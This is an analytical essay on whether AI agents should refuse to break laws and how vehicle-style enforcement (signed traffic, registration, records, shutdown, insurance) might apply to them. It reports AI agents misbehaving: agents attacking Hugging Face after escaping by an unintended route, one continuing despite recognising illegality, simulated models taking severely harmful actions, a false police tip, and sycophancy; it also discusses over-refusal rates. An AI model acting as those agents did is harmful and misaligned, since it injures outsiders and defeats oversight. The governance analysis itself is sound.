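Strict obedience to the law can also be dangerous or silly, as when a robotaxi refuses to cross a solid line to get round a delivery truck. Germany's solution is to have a remote supervisor approve the manoeuvre. This is hard to copy for an AI agent because the obvious person to ask is the user, who may be the one who wants to break the rule. The agent would need to ask someone more neutral, perhaps at the deployer, which is affordable only if the question comes up rarely.

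The law makes exceptions for many emergencies. Someone who breaks a neighbour's door to rescue a child from a fire usually has a defence, so an agent's decision to unlock the door with a code it had no permission to use might be fairly easy to justify too. An agent that never broke a rule would misapply the law. But users can invent emergencies, and the more readily an agent accepts that a rule doesn't apply in a particular case, the easier it is to deceive.

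There are also rules that almost everyone breaks. The workshop report points out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. It also cites Europe's data protection rules, which regulators enforce selectively. If software enforced them everywhere, obscure provisions would affect people in ways that legislators never intended. Agents that refused every technical breach would have much the same effect.

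*Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early statement of the idea that AI systems should follow the law, argues for obedience to a defined set of laws and calls following all laws "both hard and unnecessary". O'Keefe and colleagues would begin with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on civil wrongs.

An agent could instead judge which rules reasonable people follow. One experiment described in the workshop report compared how people and AI models decide whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and likely benefit. A model with that tendency might sensibly ignore a rule that everyone ignores, but it might also excuse a dangerous shortcut because the whole industry takes it.

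Some lawbreaking is morally right. For example, a dissident may want an agent's help to organise a peaceful protest that a dictatorship has banned. The argument for law-following AI depends partly on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, so it has little force in that case. In a democracy, someone who thinks a law is unjust can still break it without an agent's help, as protesters have long done. This defence of refusal is reasonable now, but it will weaken if people come to need agents for most of what they do.

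One critic of the early proposal argued that if a law is obviously good in every situation, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This may be true of laws against murder. But users disagree about many other things, and an agent that follows its user's preferences will cheat a ticket seller if the user wants it to.

### Power over the user

Refusal also gives power to the company that trains the agent. A driver who is late for a hospital appointment can choose to speed and accept the ticket, but an agent that refuses to speed takes that choice away from its user.

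O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by having legislatures set the limits instead of the company. The company would still decide which laws count and how sure the agent has to be before refusing. The company would probably be too cautious, because a victim might sue over a crime, while a customer whose lawful request it refused usually just leaves annoyed.

Refusals could also be unfair. The workshop report describes a hypothetical model that has learned that men commit more violent crime, and so refuses a man's request when it would grant the same request from a woman. Neither of them would necessarily find out. Publishing the rules helps to some extent. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that people can "access, understand, and help shape". Users who know the rules can at least object to them, though the rules won't reveal a bias that nobody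 intended.

This objection is weak when the user asked for something lawful. Someone who wants a market report loses nothing they were entitled to if the agent declines to steal the data for it. The agent can look for another source or explain why it stopped. Refusing to use unlawful means is therefore much easier to defend than refusing to carry out the user's own decision to break a rule.

Determined lawbreakers may avoid the restriction. Riedl and Desai note that training often makes models refuse malicious requests, but that people with the right hardware and skills can run models without this training. Refusal will probably stop more casual violations than professional ones, because a broker buying millions of tickets might set up such a model, while the man with twelve is unlikely to.

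### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's rules have covered illegal requests since the first Model Spec in 2024, which told models to comply with applicable laws and used advice on shoplifting as an example of what to refuse. The February 2025 version also said that models must not take illegal actions themselves.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

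Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the highest level of rules, which only OpenAI can write, now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". The spec also bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. On a natural reading, an agent barred from using false accounts to exceed a ticket limit also may not hire strangers to exceed it.

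Another new rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the models seem to be in a test. The rule would have been useful before the summer's break-ins. But OpenAI also changed its general rule on controlling side effects so that users can now override it, which Mowshowitz regrets.

OpenAI's new Model Spec leaves room for responses milder than refusal. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays its user's bills automatically, which should ask before paying if the payee's bank details have changed. Asking first would also suit many cases where the agent is unsure whether a request is lawful. OpenAI can also act against the user. Its *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who get round its safeguards may lose access, and that the policies are "no substitute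 for legal requirements".

Anthropic has relied more on the model's judgement. In an early version of the constitution it uses to train Claude, it told the model to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". This instruction ranks possible answers rather than banning any. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model that uses judgement should cope better with cases such as crossing a solid line to pass a delivery truck, but outsiders can test a rule more easily because it is clearer what counts as breaking it.

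### Whether the models obey

A company's published rules describe how it wants its models to behave, but the models do not always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

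Developers measure refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 results for GPT-4.5, which correctly refused between 85% and 99% of forbidden requests, depending on the test. It complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable requests, wrongly refusing the rest. The tests presumably included many requests that sound worse than they are, so the model should wrongly refuse much less often in ordinary use.

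Even a low error rate would cause many mistaken refusals, because most requests are lawful. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are unlawful, and an agent refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will refuse 95 unlawful requests and 99 lawful ones, so more than half of its refusals will be mistaken.

GPT-4.5's results also come from requests for forbidden content, whereas an agent may meet the legal problem only halfway through a task that began innocently. The results for that situation are worse. In Anthropic's simulations of the malicious-package exercise, even the newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of attempts. Nobody had told them to harm outsiders, so these were failures to refuse unlawful means.

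Better legal knowledge might not have helped. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face identified the legal problem in its written reasoning and carried on anyway. This is a problem for the proposal, because its supporters can point to rapid progress in legal reasoning but not to equally reliable obedience to the law. It is also a reason to test what agents do during long tasks, since a model that passes a law exam may still break the law to finish its work.

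### Which rules should trigger a refusal

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder runs several agents without supervision. One collects material from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms. Another looks for ideas in patents, which it may infringe. A third writes forecasts for investors that may be fraudulent. Suppose a fourth phones potential customers without checking the do-not-call register. All four may be breaking rules, but they shouldn't all respond in the same way.

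| Kind of rule | Example | Who can permit the act | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Inventing revenue to deceive investors | Usually nobody | Refuse |
| Civil wrong | Copying a patented design | The patent's owner | Seek a licence, and refuse a clear infringement |
| Regulatory rule | Phoning people on the do-not-call register | The person called, by agreeing to it | Refuse clear breaches that affect others, and warn about technicalities |
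| A website's private terms | Collecting public prices against the site's wishes | The website | Warn the user, who then decides |

A website's private terms are the weakest grounds for requiring an agent to refuse automatically. The site's owner writes them alone and can change them overnight, as Amazon could with its terms on shopping agents. If agents had to refuse every request that breached such terms, any business could impose its preferences on millions of users without legislation or a court ruling. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation, and a user may reasonably decide to risk having to pay it. Guessing a password or getting past a block is more serious, because it may be a crime as well as a breach of the terms.

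An agent should be quicker to refuse to commit a civil wrong if the victim couldn't be fully compensated. Money can usually make up for an infringed patent, but not for a false accusation that gets someone fired or for the deletion of the only copy of someone's work.

The categories are only a starting point, because they don't reliably show how serious a violation is. Crossing an empty street against the signal is an offence in some places and harms nobody. The law on ticket limits carries only civil penalties, yet opening accounts in false names clearly violates it and takes seats from other fans. The agent should refuse to open them, even though the man asked it to. If he had said only "get me twelve", it should buy four, tell him about the limit and suggest that two of his friends buy the rest.

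## Which parts of vehicle enforcement could work for AI agents

Some agents will still open accounts in false names because their training to refuse fails or someone has removed it. Authorities could deal with these agents by borrowing from vehicle enforcement, which depends on a visible number plate, a permit that the state can withdraw, one named company, a public rulebook, officers who can see the offence, records that a regulator can demand, and a way to stop the whole fleet. AI agents have only partial equivalents of these, and most are voluntary or still proposals.

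### Number plates and signed web traffic

A witness can report a car by its number plate without knowing who owns it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the plate as a model for "identity binding". Someone checks who a person or company is, then links that identity to the agent or to its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only to authorised parties, for example for a lawsuit.

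Of the methods in use today, signed web traffic is the closest to a license plate. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for it. The company behind an agent publishes a cryptographic key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with a matching private key and includes the address, and the website fetches the published key to check the signature. A program can't forge the signature without the private key, whereas any program can copy a text label of the kind Perplexity left off.

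A valid signature proves less than a license plate does. It shows that whoever controls the web address vouches for the request, but not who operates the agent. A company with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Signing is also optional, and few agents do it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Another product, BrowserUse, was advertised as able to browse "like a human" and get past systems that block bots.

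Compulsory signing would be harder to enforce than compulsory plates. Police can stop a car for having no plate, because every car on the road needs one. People's browsers don't sign anything, so a website that receives an unsigned request can't tell whether it comes from a person or from an agent that should have signed. In its charter for the *Web Bot Auth* working group, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, excludes both detecting bots that don't take part and authenticating the user behind an agent.

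Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code" (Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*). A shared register would link the code to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. At first, only individuals could register, and each could register only one agent. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports warnings that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. China published a national standard in June that includes identity codes for agents (Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). An intelligence official admitted that the United States has no unified system for identifying agents, even across its federal agencies (PYMNTS (2026), in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs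 for AI Agents*).

In the concert ticket case, a code like Estonia's would help the authorities find the man who wanted twelve seats. A web signature would lead them to the company that could stop its agent from opening false accounts. Chan and colleagues' intermediary could in principle help them find both the man and the company.

Codes that identify users pose a greater privacy risk. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Someone who could link her agent's activities across several websites might work out that she has the condition and is going to the interview. But an Estonian code could also protect people. Its original aim, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own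 ID numbers* (Stan, 2026), was to let them use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity.

Competition could also suffer, because if websites admit only bots they recognise, a new company's agent may never get in. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, records fears that the web would become more centralised and that sites would block accessibility tools. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that need no central provider. These remove one gatekeeper, but nobody has necessarily checked who is behind them.

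### Permits and a named company

The closest US proposal to a permit for AI agents is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It does not appear to have left committee.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft, would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let users' agents in through a special interface. A company would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use that interface. It could register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC could later revoke the registration of a company whose agents broke their duties to users, such as the duty to avoid foreseeable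 harm to them.

Losing this registration would be much less serious than losing a robotaxi permit, because the agent would lose its special access but the company could still sell it. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act as the user, which is how Comet shops at Amazon.

Registration might increase competition, since large platforms would have to admit their rivals' agents on fair terms. Goodman (2026), a law professor, thinks truly independent agents could limit the power of dominant platforms. But small developers would still have to pay for audits and paperwork that large ones could easily afford.

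The draft bill makes the "provider" responsible but defines it as any entity that "operates or offers" agents. Two companies could fit that description, and so could a user who runs an agent alone. A pattern of violations by its agents would count against the provider, but the bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, found no technical standard that tracks an agent's authority through every step of delegation. If one agent delegates a task to another, the website the second agent uses may therefore have no reliable way to identify who started the task.

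### Rules and witnesses

Drivers in a state share one published traffic code, but an AI agent has to deal with ordinary law, which wasn't written as instructions for software, and with the terms of each website it visits. In early 2026, Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found only one formal governance framework dedicated to such agents, from Singapore.

Warner's draft would require each large platform to file its privacy and security standards for agents with the FTC, which would publish them. This poses little risk to privacy, but it lets platforms write rules that their competitors have to follow. The draft limits the standards to what is reasonably necessary, and a provider could appeal to the FTC if a platform shut its agent out.

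Agents do most of their work where no police officer can see it. The best witness is usually the website's operator, who sees only what happens on its own pages and may have a commercial interest in complaining. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping agent. The operator may also fail to notice a violation, as the Philadelphia police did when Claude sent them a false tip.

That leaves the company behind the agent to report incidents, and it may be the only one that knows about them. Another of Warner's bills would create a system for reporting AI safety incidents, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes the system as voluntary. Cruise left the dragging out of its report even though it had a duty to report and could lose its permit, so a voluntary system will probably miss the incidents that companies most want to hide. If reporting were compulsory, a small developer would need staff to decide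 which of its agent's many mistakes counted as incidents.

### Records, and a way to stop the fleet

Agents can produce very good records, and more of them than most human conspirators leave. After the Hugging Face attack, the evaluator METR reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

Enforcement depends on who controls the records. Warner's draft requires an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for a user and to show the user those records on request, except for any that the user has told it to delete. This exception protects the user's privacy, but it would also let the man with twelve tickets erase the evidence that he had asked for them. California's robotaxi passengers cannot delete the data that the DMV can demand from a company.

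A narrower duty to keep records would intrude less on users' privacy than a duty to keep everything. The company could keep, for say a year, a sealed record of purchases, new accounts, submitted forms and the user's approvals, but not of every page the agent read. A regulator could open the part that concerned a particular violation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether identity and logging schemes for agents would work at scale or resist tampering.

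Stopping a fleet of agents should be easier than stopping a fleet of cars, as long as the agents depend on one company's servers. The company can cut them all off at once, and stopped agents won't block an ambulance as stopped cars can. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one system that freezes an agent if its supervisor disconnects, and another that quarantines an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary. Stopping an agent through its web signature is slower. The company can withdraw the signing key by deleting it from its published list, but a website keeps accepting the key until its saved copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft standard's example.

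Neither method gives a regulator the power to stop an agent. A regulator with that power would need to use it narrowly, since the same agent that opens false accounts may also be paying a disabled customer's bills. An order that only stopped the agent from opening accounts would resemble California's freeway ban, which let Waymo's cars keep driving on city streets.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance for agents could resemble California's $5 million requirement for companies that test autonomous vehicles. Chan and colleagues mention insurance as one way to reassure businesses that deal with agents, and suggest linking an agent to an insurer that has agreed to cover some of its actions. Davis Wright Tremaine lists no insurance requirement among the main parts of Warner's bill.

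A fixed insurance requirement would favour large companies. Suppose $5 million of cover for agents cost 2% a year, or $100,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a two-person company might have to close. Setting the amount by what the agent can do would be fairer, with little or no cover for one that can only read web pages and much more for one that moves money between accounts. Insurers would probably ask to see the agents' records before setting a price, which would further reduce privacy. Insurance also pays only for losses, so it would do nothing about a false police tip that cost nobody any money.

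### A notice of agent noncompliance

Suppose Congress created a notice for AI agents, modelled on California's form for robotaxis. A ticket seller finds three accounts that each bought four seats within a minute with the same payment card. All the requests carry the same company's signature.

The seller could report this, but it shouldn't issue the notice, because a website might use notices to harass a rival's agent. A California officer has no such commercial stake in a U-turn. The FTC would be a better choice, since it already enforces the law on ticket limits. It would check the complaint and send the notice to the provider. Warner's draft contains part of this procedure. A platform that shuts out an agent for failing its standards would have to report the reason to the FTC and tell the provider, which would get a provisional 14 days to fix the problem. The reports would be public, with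 personal information removed.

The evidence would have to be better than the draft web standard guarantees. The standard only requires a signature to cover the website's address, so anyone who intercepts a signed request can reuse the signature at the same site until it expires. The signature also doesn't cover what the agent typed unless the agent adds a digital fingerprint of the form's contents. Without that fingerprint, the seller could show that the company's agent had probably visited, but not that it had entered the invented names. The rules for the notice could require the fingerprint whenever an agent opens an account or buys something.

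The provider would then have 72 hours to send the FTC its records, the same time the California DMV gives a robotaxi company to pass on a notice. The records should show which software version was running, whether the agent had seen the limit, what the user had asked for, and whether the user had approved the new accounts. The provider would withhold the user's name unless a court ordered its release.

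A first notice would carry no fine, but the provider would have to correct the fault for all its users. If the corrected version did the same thing again, the FTC could stop the agent from opening accounts, and then remove the company from the register. Hiding or deleting records would carry a separate and heavier penalty. The man could still face a civil penalty under ticket law if the records showed that he knew about the limit.

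The FTC could not read every notice closely. If a popular agent carried out 10 million tasks a day and broke a rule in one out of every 100,000, it would generate 100 notices a day. The FTC would have to group them by the fault that caused them, much as NHTSA treats repeated violations by the same software as one defect.

**An agent that a company hosts.** The notice works best when the agent's browser and model both run on the company's servers. The company's signature identifies it, its records show what happened, and it can change the agent for everyone. The main difficulty arises if the company rents the model from another developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the knowledge and control lies elsewhere in the supply chain, and that regulation has to reach it there. A copy of the notice should therefore go to the model's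 developer, though the company could add an approval step itself in the meantime.

**An agent on the user's computer.** If the agent works through the man's own browser and doesn't sign its requests, it looks like a customer to the seller. The notice would go to the account holders, two of whom don't exist, or to the man, who can't correct the software. But a company like Perplexity sends the agent its instructions, so it could keep the records and make the correction. The law would have to define the provider as whoever supplies the instructions, regardless of whose computer contacts the website. The company should also create the signatures on its own servers, because a private key stored on millions of home computers would soon leak. With those two changes, the notice would work nearly as well as it does for a hosted agent.

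**A downloaded model with no known operator.** Someone could download a free model, install it on a rented server, give it a prepaid card and disappear while the agent goes on buying tickets. The model's developer can't alter a downloaded copy. Warner's draft would treat the person who set up the agent as its provider, but that doesn't help the FTC find them. Krook considers a similar case, in which the user is anonymous and nobody can establish what they intended. The result is a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody answers for it.

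A notice could still go to the company that rents out the server, which could switch it off and preserve its contents, and to the card's issuer, which could freeze the money. This is roughly like the police towing an abandoned car without finding the owner. It stops one agent but leaves every other copy of the model unaffected. If the agent ran on a laptop at home, there would be no server company, though a court could order the internet provider to name the subscriber. Ticket sellers could also demand proof of identity from every buyer, which might work, but millions of human customers would lose some privacy because of a few agents.

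### Whether cars are a good model

Critics of the comparison can point out that a robotaxi does one task, in one place, under a licence, whereas a single agent might book a flight, draft a contract and file a tax return within an hour, each under a different country's law. The DMV can check whether a car drives safely, but no agency could test an agent on everything a user might request. A company abroad can also offer its agent to Americans without an office or a vehicle that American officials could reach.

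Users also decide much more than passengers do, and sometimes they choose the offence itself, so a system that always pursued the company could let the guiltiest person go free. An agent can also do its damage in seconds, long before a notice arrives. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact stops working as a way to manage risk, and that rules for autonomous AI can't copy existing models.

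Raji and Bashir excluded 552 papers on vehicles, drones and other devices from their review because, they say, such devices are governed differently from software. They don't argue the point at length, so the number is better evidence that researchers commonly separate the two subjects than that they are right to. Even rules written for AI may not suit agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reaches that conclusion about the European Union's AI Act, which predates the widespread use of agents, partly because of how the Act assigns monitoring and enforcement.

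The driving permit is a poor model for AI agents because a general licence would be either meaningless or impossible to earn. A permit for one risky activity, such as moving customers' money, might work.

The objections have less force against the rest of vehicle enforcement, because the hardest problems with robotaxis also arise with AI agents. Officials had to decide which party to name and then get evidence from a company that had reasons to withhold it, and neither task had much to do with roads. Mukherjee and Chang use the same method to trace fault in a vehicle collision and in a cartel formed by pricing software, which suggests that the same questions apply to agents even where vehicle rules don't.

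Tesla owners could choose whether to switch on the rolling stop, but the regulator still went to Tesla, which had offered the feature. With agents, good records would show whether the user had chosen the violation or the software had committed it without being told to, so regulators could name the company first without excusing the user. Borders matter less when an agent needs something from a website, such as a ticket, because the website can refuse agents from unregistered providers, wherever those providers are based.

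That doesn't help against an agent that breaks in. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, and the company could have used an identifier to find out immediately whom to call. But those agents had reached the internet by a route OpenAI never intended, so they might well not have had one.
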